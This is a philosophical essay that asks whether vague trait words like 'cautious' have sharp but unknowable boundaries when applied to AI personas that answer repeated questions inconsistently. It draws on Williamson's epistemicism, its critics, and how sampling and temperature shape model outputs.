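# Epistemicism about AI persona traits: hidden facts or genuine indeterminacy?

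## What could it mean that an AI persona answers the same question differently each time?

An AI persona is the character that a language model presents in conversation, such as the assistant Claude, with its apparent temperament, preferences and opinions. People ask personas about themselves, and researchers give them questionnaires that psychologists wrote for humans. The answers often vary. A persona that describes itself as careful in one conversation may call itself adventurous in the next. Whether there is a truth about what such a persona is like depends partly on how the model works and partly on words like "careful", whose limits no one can state exactly. Philosophers call these words vague and disagree about how they work. According to epistemicism, the theory of vagueness that the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, a vague word has an exact boundary, but we cannot know where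 it lies. Williamson developed the theory for ordinary words such as "heap", and applying it to AI personas extends his work.

Suppose someone opens 100 new conversations with a persona and in each one asks only whether it would rather play it safe than take a risk. It answers yes 68 times and no 32 times. Is the persona cautious?

The numbers are invented, but researchers do use this procedure. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, put similar questions to 54 models, usually ten times each. One question asks whether the respondent, compared with others, is willing to take risks or tries to avoid them. Their main analysis kept the 29 models that were competent enough at the tasks and coherent enough in their answers for a score to be meaningful. Answers often vary less than the 68 to 32 split in the example, however. In *Instruction-Tuned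 Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model played various personas and answered opinion questions, 50 times for each pairing of persona and question. In 57 of 100 pairings, all 50 answers were the same.

### From text to probabilities

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how the transformer, the usual design, does this. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second layer combines and enriches that information. After the last block, a matrix converts the vector into probabilities.

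A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token from its weights and the context. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is the text so far: any instructions from the company that runs the service, the user's question, and any part of the reply already written. The same weights and context give the same probabilities. Chance enters only afterwards, when a program draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. The program adds the new token to the context and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next one.

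If the persona may reply only "yes" or "no", we can read its answer distribution (the probabilities of the possible answers) after a single forward pass. It might be 0.68 for yes and 0.32 for no. Most replies are longer, and many models write out some reasoning first. The probability of a yes is then the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that amount to a yes. Nobody could list all those texts, but the weights, context and sampling settings still determine the sum.

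Asking the question in 100 conversations gives an estimate of that sum. If the true figure is 0.68, about 95 per cent of such experiments would produce between about 59 and 77 yeses. An estimate from ten conversations is much less reliable, because nearly one experiment in five would produce five or fewer yeses.

Changing the context can shift the distribution itself. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), a "cautious" prompt made Llama-3.1-Instruct more averse to risk and an "aggressive" prompt made it less so. *PICon* (2026) asked personas the same basic questions about themselves again in new sessions, and just shuffling the order of the questions could change the answers, even without sampling noise. A figure such as 68 per cent therefore describes a persona in a particular context, here an otherwise empty conversation.

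### Temperature and seed

The figure also depends on a setting, the temperature, which the operator of the model chooses. Before there are probabilities there are scores, one for each token. If token i has the score z(i) and the temperature is T, its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. A low temperature exaggerates differences between the scores and a high one flattens them. Take a persona that must answer with one word and whose probability of "yes" is 68 per cent at temperature 1. At 0.5 it rises to 82 per cent and at 0.2 to 98 per cent; at 2 it falls to 59 per cent. The weights are the same throughout.

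When a model gives steady answers, some of that steadiness may come from a low temperature setting. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) ran each query ten times at temperature 0.2, and two of its three models were almost perfectly consistent. The setting cannot explain all of the steadiness, since models also differ from one another at temperature 1. At that temperature in *CogGym* (2026), repeated answers from GPT-5.2 showed 72 per cent of the variability found across human participants, and those from Claude Opus showed only 10 per cent.

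At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the persona in the example would say yes 100 times out of 100. A persona with a 51 per cent probability of "yes" would do the same, so unanimous answers at temperature 0 show which answer is more probable but not by how much.

In practice, even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, reports that one model produced 80 different texts when given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change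 the result, and on a busy server that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. When the engineers made the order of addition independent of the load, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The model's mathematical function therefore gives exactly one distribution for each context, but ordinary servers compute it with small errors.

The remaining chance comes from the seed. Sampling programs rarely use true randomness. They calculate a series of random-looking numbers from a starting number, the seed, and each number in the series picks a token. Suppose the next number is 0.31, and the program counts anything below 0.68 as "yes" and anything above it as "no". The persona says yes. If the program had listed "no" first and given it everything below 0.32, the same 0.31 would have produced a no. Reusing the seed with the same settings and the same order of arithmetic gives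 the same answer each time, so repeats add nothing to what the first run showed. Another seed may produce the other answer from the same weights.

### Model, conversation and persona

"The AI is cautious" could be a claim about the model, a single conversation, or the persona. The model is the function that the weights define, and it can serve thousands of conversations at once. A conversation is that function applied to one growing text. The persona is the character whose lines the model produces. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the model to an author. Training on a large body of text enables it to produce many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to speak of the character's beliefs and goals, but riskier to speak that way of the model.

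Under the persona selection model, training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants rather than one consistent Assistant, and both chance and context affect which of them appears in a given conversation. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, likewise describes a model as maintaining a distribution over possible characters. He also says that we don't have to settle on one referent for the word "I" when a model produces it. When an assistant says "I am still learning", "I" must refer to something that outlasts the conversation, because nothing in the conversation will change the weights before it ends. If the same assistant denies a remark that it made in another window, "I" has to refer only to the participant in this conversation.

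Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we are talking to virtual entities, each tied to a single conversation thread. Beckmann and Butlin defend a closely related view and add two other candidates for what we are talking to. Both give personas a larger role, one at the level of the single conversation and the other at the level of the model.

The choice affects what there is to explain. If every conversation has its own speaker, the result resembles a poll in which 68 out of 100 people prefer to play safe, which would not be puzzling. But people in a poll differ from each other before they are asked, whereas the 100 speakers have the same weights and the same context until the first draw. If one of them was cautious at that point, it is hard to see how the others were not. Many claims about personas are also plainly meant to hold across conversations. Developers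 describe an assistant's character in general, and Fish and colleagues give each model one score on each of their measures of risk preference. So even if every conversation has its own speaker, we can still ask whether the character that all 100 conversations have in common is cautious.

### Three kinds of trait claim

A trait claim is a statement that a persona has some disposition, preference, belief or biographical detail. One example is "The persona is cautious." Caution comes in degrees and has more than one dimension. In the study by Fish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 was relatively tolerant of risk in a survey about activities such as whitewater rafting, but relatively averse to it in choices between lotteries with large hypothetical prizes. The vagueness of the word matters for claims like this, because someone who knew the probability of every answer the model could give would still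 have to decide how much each kind of question counts towards being cautious.

Vagueness hardly matters to specific details, such as "the persona had a dog as a child" or, in a game of twenty questions, "the persona is thinking of 7". If a persona claims a childhood dog in 68 conversations and denies it in 32, the problem isn't that the word "dog" is vague, but that the persona had no childhood. To test how stable the self-image of 18 models is, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, took a list of security questions, removed those that presuppose a human life, such as the name of a first girlfriend, and kept 52 about matters like a favourite flower. Each model answered each question in ten separate sessions. The score for a question is the sum of the squared shares of the different answers, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 1 and a split of 68 to 32 scores about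 0.56. Li and colleagues take high variability as a sign that the persona is "arbitrary and session-dependent". That may be right, but it is less safe to infer from consistent answers that a persona is not arbitrary, because it could claim the same childhood dog in every session and score 1.

The remaining kind is beliefs, which people hold to some degree. A persona that thinks rain is 70 per cent likely might answer "probably" in all 100 conversations, so its degree of belief and the spread of its answers are different quantities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's underlying belief about a case from many of its responses, then tested how well a single, directly requested probability could replace them. With the best models, the stated number kept over 90 per cent of the inferred belief's predictive power, but weak models did much worse. For beliefs, a yes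 or a no may be too coarse a report of something that the model represents as a number.

### Five readings of the split

What, then, is the truth about the persona that says yes 68 times? There are at least five answers.

- On the sharp-boundary reading, which is the epistemicist one, the word "cautious" has an exact cut-off that we cannot know, and the persona falls on one side of it. It is either cautious or not, and 68 yeses do not tell us which.
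- On the latent-state reading, the model has one underlying state, and the sampled answers are noisy signs of it, much as the readings of a poor thermometer scatter around the real temperature.
- On the arbitrary-fact reading, one of the two answers is true of the persona although nothing in the weights or in our language selects it.
- On the indeterminacy reading, there is no fact as to whether the persona is cautious.
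- On the distribution reading, the 68-to-32 distribution is the whole fact. Nothing further lies hidden behind it, and nothing is missing either.

The distributions over characters that Shanahan and Marks and colleagues describe come closest to the last of these, but they are not the same, because each character could still be definitely cautious or definitely bold, with only the selection of the character left to chance.

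The sharp-boundary and latent-state readings both imply that there is something about the persona we do not know, but they concern different kinds of ignorance. One kind is ignorance of the model's state. A user who has seen 100 answers knows the probability of a yes only to within about nine percentage points. Ten thousand conversations would narrow that to about one point, and an engineer with the weights could calculate the probability of a one-word answer directly. If some internal state lies behind the answers, better instruments might find that too.

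The other is ignorance of where the boundary of a word lies, and none of these measures reduces it. Suppose the engineer knows that the probability of a yes is exactly 0.68, and knows the corresponding figure for every other question. Whether this makes the persona cautious remains open, just as knowing a person's height to the millimetre can leave open whether he is tall. Conversely, a laboratory could know the boundary but not the probability. It might stipulate that "cautious" means a probability above 0.7 on this one question at temperature 1. After 100 conversations with 68 yeses, it would still not know on which side of that boundary the persona falls.

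## What does epistemicism say, and how would it explain our ignorance of a persona's traits?

Imagine 1,001 personas in a line. In fresh conversations at temperature 1, each answers the question about playing it safe. The first always answers yes, the second does so 99.9 per cent of the time, the third 99.8 per cent, and so on down to the last, which always answers no. Number 321 answers yes 68 per cent of the time, like the persona in the earlier example. The first persona is cautious and the last is not. Where in the line does caution end?

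Puzzles of this form are ancient. In the best-known version, which Williamson (2016) retells, someone removes the grains of a heap one at a time. Taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet in the end no grains are left. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. For personas it runs as follows:

1. The persona that always answers yes is cautious.
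2. If any persona in the line is cautious, so is the next one.
3. Therefore the persona that never answers yes is cautious.

Williamson and his critics write about heaps, height and baldness, not AI. To apply their arguments to personas, we have to simplify by assuming that "cautious" depends only on the rate of yes answers to this one question, much as philosophers pretend that "tall" depends only on height.

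The second premise cannot be right, because it implies that if the persona that always answers yes is cautious, so is the one that never does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* credits the logician George Boolos with observing that such premises have absurd consequences even without the step-by-step argument. The premise is tempting because neighbours in the line are so alike. Near the 68 per cent mark, a statistician would need about 3.4 million conversations with each of two neighbours to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

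In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a false generalisation has at least one exception. So if the second premise is false, some persona in the line is cautious while its neighbour, which says yes 0.1 percentage points less often, is not. Most people find this incredible, but epistemicists accept it. On the view in Williamson's (1997) *Précis of "Vagueness"*, someone who calls a borderline persona cautious has said something true or something false, but nobody can find out which.

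### The argument for bivalence

Bivalence is the principle that every statement that says something is either true or false. Williamson defends it by trying to deny it and deriving a contradiction. He needs two principles about truth and falsity, which Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, states in this form:

(T) If an utterance says that P, it is true if and only if P.

(F) If an utterance says that P, it is false if and only if not P.

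Now take an utterance of "Persona 321 is cautious".

1. Suppose that the utterance is neither true nor false.
2. Then it is not true, so by (T) persona 321 is not cautious.
3. It is not false either, so by (F) it is not the case that persona 321 is not cautious.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is wrong.
5. By classical logic, the utterance is either true or false.

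In his 1994 book *Vagueness*, Williamson defends (T) and (F) by arguing that an utterance is true as long as things are as it says. If someone says that a man is thin, the utterance fails to be true only if the man is not thin.

Philosophers who think that borderline statements lack a truth value reject (T) and (F), at least in the sense that steps 2 and 3 require. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, explains how they can do so consistently. Suppose that "Persona 321 is cautious" has no truth value. Then the claim that it is true is false, so the two sides of (T) do not match, since one is false and the other has no truth value. These philosophers can still agree that whenever one side is true, so is the other. But that weaker connection does not let us infer "persona 321 is not cautious" from "the utterance is not true". Supervaluationists, who count a vague sentence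 as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, resist the argument on similar grounds.

Wright would not assert step 1. In his view, a borderline case is one that has been left open, so two competent judges may disagree about it without either being at fault. Saying that the utterance is neither true nor false implies that both judges are mistaken. An opponent who never says this avoids the contradiction, but still needs to resist step 5, which uses classical logic to go from "not neither" to "either". Intuitionists, who follow a stricter logic first developed for mathematics, reject that step.

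Dorr thinks the dispute about utterances is irrelevant, because the same conclusion follows without mentioning truth. Either persona 321 is cautious or it is not. We do not know that it is, nor that it is not. So there is something we do not know. Rejecting (T) and (F) does not block this shorter argument, which depends on the law of excluded middle, "P or not P", and on the assumption that a person could be ignorant of whichever half holds.

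### Two more arguments for a sharp boundary

Wright also examines an argument by Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, about identical things that change at the same speed. Suppose two copies of a model go through the same training, which slowly makes their personas more cautious, and copy A starts a moment before copy B. It seems obvious that A will finish becoming cautious first. There must then be a moment when A's persona is cautious and B's is not. But we can make the difference between the two personas at that moment as small as we like by shortening the head start. "Cautious" must therefore have an exact threshold.

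Wright replies that whatever starts first finishes first only if the end of the process is at least as precise as its beginning. Training begins to have an effect as soon as the rate of yes answers rises at all, which is a precise event. But "has become cautious" is vague, and a head start of a second may make no definite difference to when it applies. The reply is coherent, but it relies on a notion of definite truth, which an epistemicist would interpret as truth we can know. Neither Sorensen's argument nor Wright's reply will persuade the other side about whether there is an exact moment of becoming cautious.

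Epistemicism gets better support from a comparison with its rivals. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, opposes the view but points out that other theories also have the unknowable boundaries that people dislike in it. If borderline statements are neither true nor false, then somewhere in the line the last persona of which "cautious" is true is next to one of which it is neither true nor false. If truth instead comes in degrees from 0 to 1, the last persona that is cautious to degree 1 is next to one that is cautious to a slightly lower degree. We cannot find these boundaries either, so a theory gains little by giving up bivalence if it still has them. Williamson adds that classical logic is simpler and more powerful than its competitors and has a long record of success. In a passage that Wright quotes, he even says that it would be sensible to keep classical logic by adopting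 epistemicism, despite philosophical criticisms in which nobody could find a fallacy.

### Why we cannot find the boundary

Williamson's explanation of why we can't find the boundary, if it exists, starts from the principle that a person who could easily have been wrong does not know, even if she is right. Suppose a user judges personas by her impressions from a few chats, which cannot distinguish a rate of 68 per cent from one of 64. If she believes that a persona's rate is above 65 per cent, and it is 68, her belief is true but lucky. To know, she needs the rate to be far enough above 65 that her method would not have misled her. Williamson calls this buffer a margin for error.

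Better measurement shrinks this margin, so the margin cannot explain our ignorance about persona 321 once we know its exact rate. Dorr illustrates this problem with necessary truths. One example is the statement that any persona with a rate of 68 per cent is cautious. If this is true, it is necessarily true, given the simplification about what "cautious" depends on. There is then no nearby situation in which what it says is false, so an ordinary margin for error cannot explain why we do not know it.

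Williamson therefore thinks the danger comes from language. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he explains that the sentence "Jack is bald" could change from true to false in two ways. Jack could have more hair, which Williamson calls a worldly difference. Or Jack's scalp could be exactly as it is while people used the word "bald" very slightly differently, so that it stood for a more demanding standard. Williamson calls this a semantic difference, and he traces our ignorance in borderline cases to semantic differences too small for native speakers to notice.

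Following the philosopher John Hawthorne, the literature calls this sensitivity of meaning semantic plasticity. Magidor's *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness* uses the word "tall" to show how it blocks knowledge. To apply the explanation to a persona, suppose someone truly believes what she would express by saying "Persona 321 is cautious". People could easily have used "cautious" a little more strictly, which would have made its boundary a little higher. Nobody would have noticed, and she would still have accepted the sentence, which would then have been false. So although her belief is true, it isn't knowledge, because she could too easily have been wrong.

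The boundary depends on the habits of many speakers, and nobody can trace the effect of each. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares Williamson's threshold to a long-term weather forecast, where a butterfly flapping its wings in one country might set off a tornado in another.

### An example with a cut-off of 65 per cent

Suppose that the boundary of "cautious" is actually a rate of 65 per cent, but could easily have been anywhere from 60 to 70 per cent if people had used the word slightly differently. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* describes Williamson's picture, in which one sharp interpretation of the language is correct, but others close to it could easily have been correct without our noticing. We can know that a sentence is true only if it is true under all of these interpretations. This gives the following results for four personas.

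| Rate of yes answers | Cautious, with the actual cut-off of 65%? | Cautious, with cut-offs from 60% to 70%? | Can we know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Yes | With all of them | Yes |
| 68% | Yes | With some of them | No |
| 62% | No | With some of them | No |
| 50% | No | With none of them | Yes |

The persona at 68 per cent is cautious, and nobody can know it.

After 100 conversations with 68 yeses, the 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from about 59 to 77 per cent, so an observer cannot rule out a rate below 65. If the rate holds over 10,000 conversations, the interval narrows to about 67.1 to 68.9 per cent. The whole interval then lies above the actual cut-off, so sampling error no longer prevents the observer from reaching the right answer. But the interval also lies inside the range from 60 to 70, and further conversations will not move it out of that range.

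For a persona at 75 per cent, more conversations do help. With 100, the interval is about 66.5 to 83.5 per cent, which overlaps the range of possible cut-offs. With 10,000, it is about 74.2 to 75.8 per cent, well outside that range, so the observer can know that the persona is cautious. Epistemicism therefore implies that we can know the clear cases, but that the doubtful ones will remain so however many conversations we observe.

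The range from 60 to 70 per cent has unclear edges too. A use of the word counts as nearby if it is sufficiently similar to the actual one, and *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* points out that "sufficiently similar" is itself vague. On the epistemicist view, that phrase also has an exact but unknown boundary. We may therefore be able to know that a persona at 70.1 per cent is cautious without being able to tell that we can know it.

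If a laboratory stipulated its own cut-off for a trait, it would be using the word in a new sense, and the uncertainty about the old sense would remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with the riddle of whether someone who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him. A speaker can stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but this only replaces the original question with a different one in the same words.

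### What complete knowledge of the weights would leave open

On Williamson's account, an engineer who works out from the weights that persona 321's exact rate is 68 still does not know whether the persona is cautious, because the cut-off for "cautious" could easily have been above or below 68.

On this view, the persona's caution still depends on the model. Given what "cautious" actually means, two personas with the same weights, context and settings are either both cautious or both not. The weights determine whether a persona is cautious, but we cannot work out the answer from them. In *What makes it a heap?*, Williamson argues that one of the deepest sources of resistance to his view is the assumption that we could reach every truth from truths in a precise scientific language. Someone who feels that a full, precise description of the weights must reveal whether the persona is cautious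 is making that assumption.

The claim that the model has a discoverable hidden state differs from the sharp-boundary claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes relative borderline cases, which are borderline only for a given method of inquiry, from absolute ones, which no method could settle. A boy may be a relative borderline case of obesity for people who judge by eye, until his mother calculates his body mass index. On the latent-state reading, the split answers make the persona a relative borderline case, and a better instrument might resolve it. On the sharp-boundary reading, the persona is an absolute borderline case.

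Suppose researchers did find such a state, a quantity inside the model that drives the cautious answers and has the value 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. This would strongly support the latent-state reading. An epistemicist would then ask whether 0.41 is enough for caution, because the boundary of "cautious" would be unknown on this scale too. The discovery would remove the doubt only if caution depended on this quantity and its values fell into two groups far apart, say near 0.05 and near 0.95, so that no persona was close to the boundary, wherever it lay.

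A failure to find any hidden state would not count against epistemicism either. The theory makes no prediction about how answers are distributed or what researchers will find in a network, so its support must come from logic and the philosophy of language. It also applies only to ignorance that comes from vague words. Semantic plasticity gives no reason to believe in a hidden number in a game of twenty questions, because slight changes in how people use "7" would not affect whether a persona is thinking of 7.

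### Does the explanation of our ignorance work?

A philosopher could accept sharp boundaries and still reject Williamson's account of why we cannot find them. Mario Gómez-Torrente accuses him of equivocation, or using an expression in different senses within one argument. The charge covers both the ordinary margins for error and the version about language. Such an equivocation could arise with personas. A user who judges by impression "could easily have been wrong" about a rate of 68 per cent, and nobody would say that she knows it is above 65. An engineer who has the exact rate "could easily have been wrong" only in the sense that her words could have meant something else. It takes a separate argument to show that this second kind of luck also rules out knowledge.

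Gómez-Torrente also argues that the ordinary principles have unacceptable consequences, and that the linguistic ones are compatible with the falsity of epistemicism. The linguistic principle requires a belief to be true under every nearby use of the word. In the example of the 65 per cent cut-off, if every nearby use put the boundary at exactly 65, someone who believed that it was 65 would meet the requirement. The principle therefore produces ignorance only when combined with plasticity, the claim that slight changes in use move the boundary. Williamson replied in *Epistemicist models (2002)* that Gómez-Torrente and another critic, Delia Graff, had improved our understanding of the fine structure of vagueness without undermining the epistemicist interpretation of it. He can agree that plasticity is an extra premise, because if use determines the boundary at all, it would be strange for the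 boundary never to move when use changes.

The linguistic principle is harder to defend. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant for most of their paper that vague words have sharp cut-offs, but argue that Williamson's principle still does not explain why we cannot know them. Dorr asks whether we really lack a way of forming beliefs that would avoid error in the nearby situations. If people used "cautious" more strictly, a speaker who had learned the word from them might be stricter too, and so might not have made the mistake of calling persona 321 cautious. Williamson needs the change in use to be spread so thinly over the community that this speaker's verdict stays the same. That seems plausible for a word with millions of users, but it is an assumption about how people learn words.

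Magidor finds a further problem in sentences about the word itself. In the example, the sentence "The word 'cautious' refers to having a rate of at least 65 per cent" is true, but nobody can know it. Because the sentence mentions the word "cautious" without using it, a shift in the word's meaning would not change the sentence's meaning. Williamson answers that "refers" is plastic as well. Magidor rejects his conclusion that the sentence is borderline, and holds that it is definitely true although unknown. It is also definite that if the word refers to that rate, then a persona is cautious if and only if it has that rate. Yet where exactly caution begins is a borderline matter. An epistemicist can therefore keep the boundary, but has to give up the widely accepted principle that definite premises never have a borderline consequence.

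### Wright's complaint that it explains too little

Wright thinks margins for error explain only part of our ignorance. They may explain why nobody can know of two neighbours in the line that one is cautious and the other is not. But with the boundary at 65 per cent, the personas at 67.0 and 66.9 are both cautious, so the boundary does not lie between them. We cannot know this either, and Wright sees no way to extend the explanation to such cases.

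The version about language works better here than Williamson allows. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary could have fallen between 66.9 and 67.0, and the statement that it does not lie there would have been false. By Williamson's own standard, nobody can know that this statement is true.

Wright next objects that margins for error do not explain why we lack justification for placing the boundary at a particular point. We have no idea what it would be like even to have good grounds for placing it there. The margin-for-error explanation depends on the fact that nobody can know a falsehood, but people can have justified beliefs that are false, so it does not extend to justified belief. Wright suggests a simpler explanation, which is that our ordinary standards recognise no significant difference between neighbours in a series. An epistemicist could accept this and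 still hold that there is a boundary, but the explanation does not rely on margins for error.

Wright's example of a row of canes shows the most serious difficulty. The canes range from under 5 feet 6 inches to over 6 feet 6 inches, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the one before. Someone who judges by eye cannot know which cane is the last to be less than 6 feet long. A margin for error explains this ignorance, but the ignorance disappears once he uses a tape measure. Wright argues that Williamson has at most explained why we cannot find a boundary by our usual methods, not why no other method could find it.

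Moving from 100 conversations with a persona to 10,000 and then to the weights is like measuring the cane with a tape measure. An epistemicist can explain why measuring settles whether the cane is less than 6 feet long but not whether the persona is cautious. We know exactly which property "less than 6 feet long" stands for, but we do not know exactly which property "cautious" stands for. Wright anticipates this answer and asks why we cannot find out. Suppose an investigator had a record of every use of the word and the correct theory of how use determines meaning. If people had used the word differently, her record would have been different and so would her conclusion. Her belief about the boundary would not be true by luck, and it could count as knowledge.

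Semantic plasticity therefore explains the ignorance of people who rely on their ordinary grasp of the word, including everyone who now studies personas. It does not show that the boundary is unknowable in principle. This objection does not affect the claim about the weights, because even Wright's ideal method would consist of studying how people talk, and studying the persona alone would still not reveal whether it is cautious.

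### MacFarlane on what speakers mean

MacFarlane objects to the hidden boundaries themselves. He argues that a speaker who asserts something intends her listeners to recognise what she is asking them to accept. This premise alone doesn't threaten epistemicism, because a listener can understand the claim that the Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building without knowing the height of either. He could likewise understand "this persona is cautious" as placing the persona above the threshold for caution, whatever that is.

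The trouble is that speakers are free to draw the line in different places. MacFarlane pictures eleven apples with diameters from 52 to 92 millimetres. A speaker may ask for "the large apple", treating only the biggest as large, or for "a few of the large apples", treating several as large. Neither request misuses the word. Someone choosing among eleven personas can likewise ask for "the cautious one" or for "one of the cautious ones". So if there is a threshold, it varies with the occasion. It cannot be the one the speaker has in mind, because she rarely has an exact one. If an epistemicist calls it "the threshold of this context", MacFarlane replies that a listener learns no more from this than from "that's a nice one" when nobody can see what the speaker is pointing at.

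He finds further evidence in how people talk about borderline cases. Once we know an apple's size, it is odd to say "I can't tell whether it is large" and natural to say "we could count it as large", which sounds like a decision. If there were a hidden fact, we should be willing to say that the apple is "probably large", just as we might say that it is probably bigger than a baseball seen from far away. After ten conversations with a persona, it is natural to say "I can't tell whether it is cautious", but that may only be because we do not yet know its rate. A fair test needs a persona whose rate everyone knows to be 68 per cent, and for that persona "we could count it as cautious" does sound better.

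Other habits of speech favour epistemicism. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a professor who says that Martha is a woman, then learns that she is younger than she looks and is a borderline case. He withdraws the assertion and says that she might or might not be a woman. People do not react this way when they learn that a word has a second correct spelling. If calling Martha a woman were merely one permissible choice, it is hard to see why he should lose confidence.

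One can also reply to the complaint about probabilities by imagining someone who bets, for each of the 1,000 gaps between neighbours in the line of personas, that the boundary is not there. If she won every bet, the last persona would be cautious. It isn't, so she must have lost one, and she ought to give each gap some probability, however small, of containing the boundary. This reply assumes that one of the gaps contains the boundary. Classical logic supports that assumption, but MacFarlane understands it differently.

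On MacFarlane's alternative view, people who call a persona cautious are partly describing it and partly proposing a way to use the word. They may have agreed to count a rate of 75 per cent as cautious and 50 per cent as not, without a plan for the rates in between. In that case, no fact about the boundary is hidden from them. MacFarlane can still accept that every persona is cautious or not cautious, and even a form of bivalence based on (T) and (F), because he thinks "true" is vague in the same way as "cautious". If he is right, the argument for bivalence does not by itself show that there is an unknown boundary.

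Replying to Wright, Williamson (1996) maintains in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness* that we can understand what we say without being able to tell whether it is true. People who talk about cautious personas could then share a meaning whose exact limits none of them knows. But MacFarlane has already granted that speakers can use a threshold without knowing where it is. He denies that anything in their situation selects one threshold over its neighbours. An epistemicist therefore needs something other than the speakers' intentions, which do not select one.

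## Can the way people use trait words fix a sharp boundary for an AI persona?

Suppose that, in the line of 1,001 personas, "cautious" stops applying just below a rate of 65 per cent. If neither the weights nor speakers' intentions can explain why the boundary is there and not at 66, the remaining candidate is the whole pattern of use: what people call cautious, where they hesitate and when they correct each other. Nothing in this pattern seems to favour 65 over 66. This is the most common objection to epistemicism, and Wright considers it the most fundamental.

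Wright says that if "tall" has an exact lower limit, it might be 5 feet 10 and 13/31 inches. He asks what in our attitudes, our practices or the causes of our using the word could set the limit there. He objects that epistemicists cannot even sketch an explanation, though he doesn't demand a complete theory of how words come to refer to things, which nobody has.

Speakers do sometimes rely on facts they don't know to fix a word's boundary. People talked about water before anyone knew its chemistry, and they meant whatever that liquid turned out to be. Wright contrasts this with telling someone to stand "roughly here". The speaker doesn't intend for anyone to discover the exact edge of the area, and would have no idea how to look for it. "Cautious" would be more like "water" if human caution turned out to be a single well-defined condition. Even then, an AI persona might not be the sort of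 thing that can have it.

### Williamson's reply

Williamson accepts that use determines meaning, but only in the weak sense that two communities cannot mean different things by a word unless their use of it differs in some way. No formula lets us work out the word's boundary from how people use it.

If we asked 1,000 speakers about every persona in the line, there would be a last persona that all of them called cautious and a last one that more than half did. Use fixes both boundaries exactly. Williamson denies that either boundary has to separate truth from falsity, because whole communities can be mistaken. He also replies to his critics that they cannot say in detail how use makes "cautious" true of even the first persona in the line.

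*Vagueness and Legal Theory*, a thesis on vagueness in the law, responds to that challenge with the example of cats and dogs. People use the words "cat" and "dog" to distinguish the two kinds of animal. They have no rule for an animal halfway between, and the words serve their purpose without one. If such an animal turned up, people would have to decide what to call it. This is only a sketch of how use works, but it explains the clear cases without implying that the unclear ones have answers.

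The same work tests Williamson's view on a community of two. One speaker is disposed to say that it is dark from 8.30, the other from 8.50, so at 8.40 they disagree. On Williamson's account, their habits determine which of them is right, and even which nanosecond is the first dark one. Further facts, such as how firmly each holds to an opinion and who usually defers to whom, don't seem to give a reason for choosing one nanosecond over the next.

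In a larger community, we must also ask whose habits count. "English speaker" is vague, since it is unclear whether some young children and learners qualify. If the way English speakers use that phrase fixes its boundary, we need to know who they are before we can work out from their use who qualifies. An epistemicist might reply that the group and the meaning of the phrase determine each other, like two unknowns in a pair of equations. But such equations can have several solutions, and then something else must determine which one is correct.

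The lack of a formula doesn't rule out a sharp boundary, but anyone who believes in one must still rely on the argument for bivalence.

### When use is evenly balanced

Suppose that equal numbers of speakers affirm and deny that the persona at 65 per cent is cautious, with equal confidence and equally good reasons. Williamson answers that truth and falsity are not on a par, because an utterance that expresses a proposition is false if it is not true. Evenly divided use does not make "This persona is cautious" true, so the sentence is false, and nothing else has to break the tie.

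However, if support for calling personas "cautious" falls steadily along the line, opinion will be exactly balanced for hardly any of them, and the rule settles only those cases. It also does not explain why the balance of opinion should matter, given that Williamson does not equate truth with majority assent.

The result can also conflict with how people speak. A community might treat everyone as either cautious or bold. In a balanced case, "cautious" is false by default, and "bold" is false by the same reasoning. The speakers are then wrong to think that everyone is one or the other. An epistemicist can accept this, but it is awkward for a theory that derives meaning from use to imply that something all the users agree on is false.

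Dorr mentions cases in which the default may not help. "Kilimanjaro" might refer to one of two slightly different masses of rock, although speakers are related to both in exactly the same way. Dorr also mentions the two square roots of −1, which mathematicians call i and −i, although nothing in their practice distinguishes the two. If it is false of each candidate that the name refers to it, the name refers to nothing. The name of an AI persona could raise the same difficulty if it might stand equally well for the character at one temperature or at another.

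### Do personas make the objection worse?

People developed words like "cautious" to describe one another. Nobody can reset a person and ask the same question a thousand times, so speakers have never had to decide what proportion of the answers must be cautious for the person to count as cautious. Applying the objection to personas goes beyond the examples that Williamson and his critics use, and it requires several further choices.

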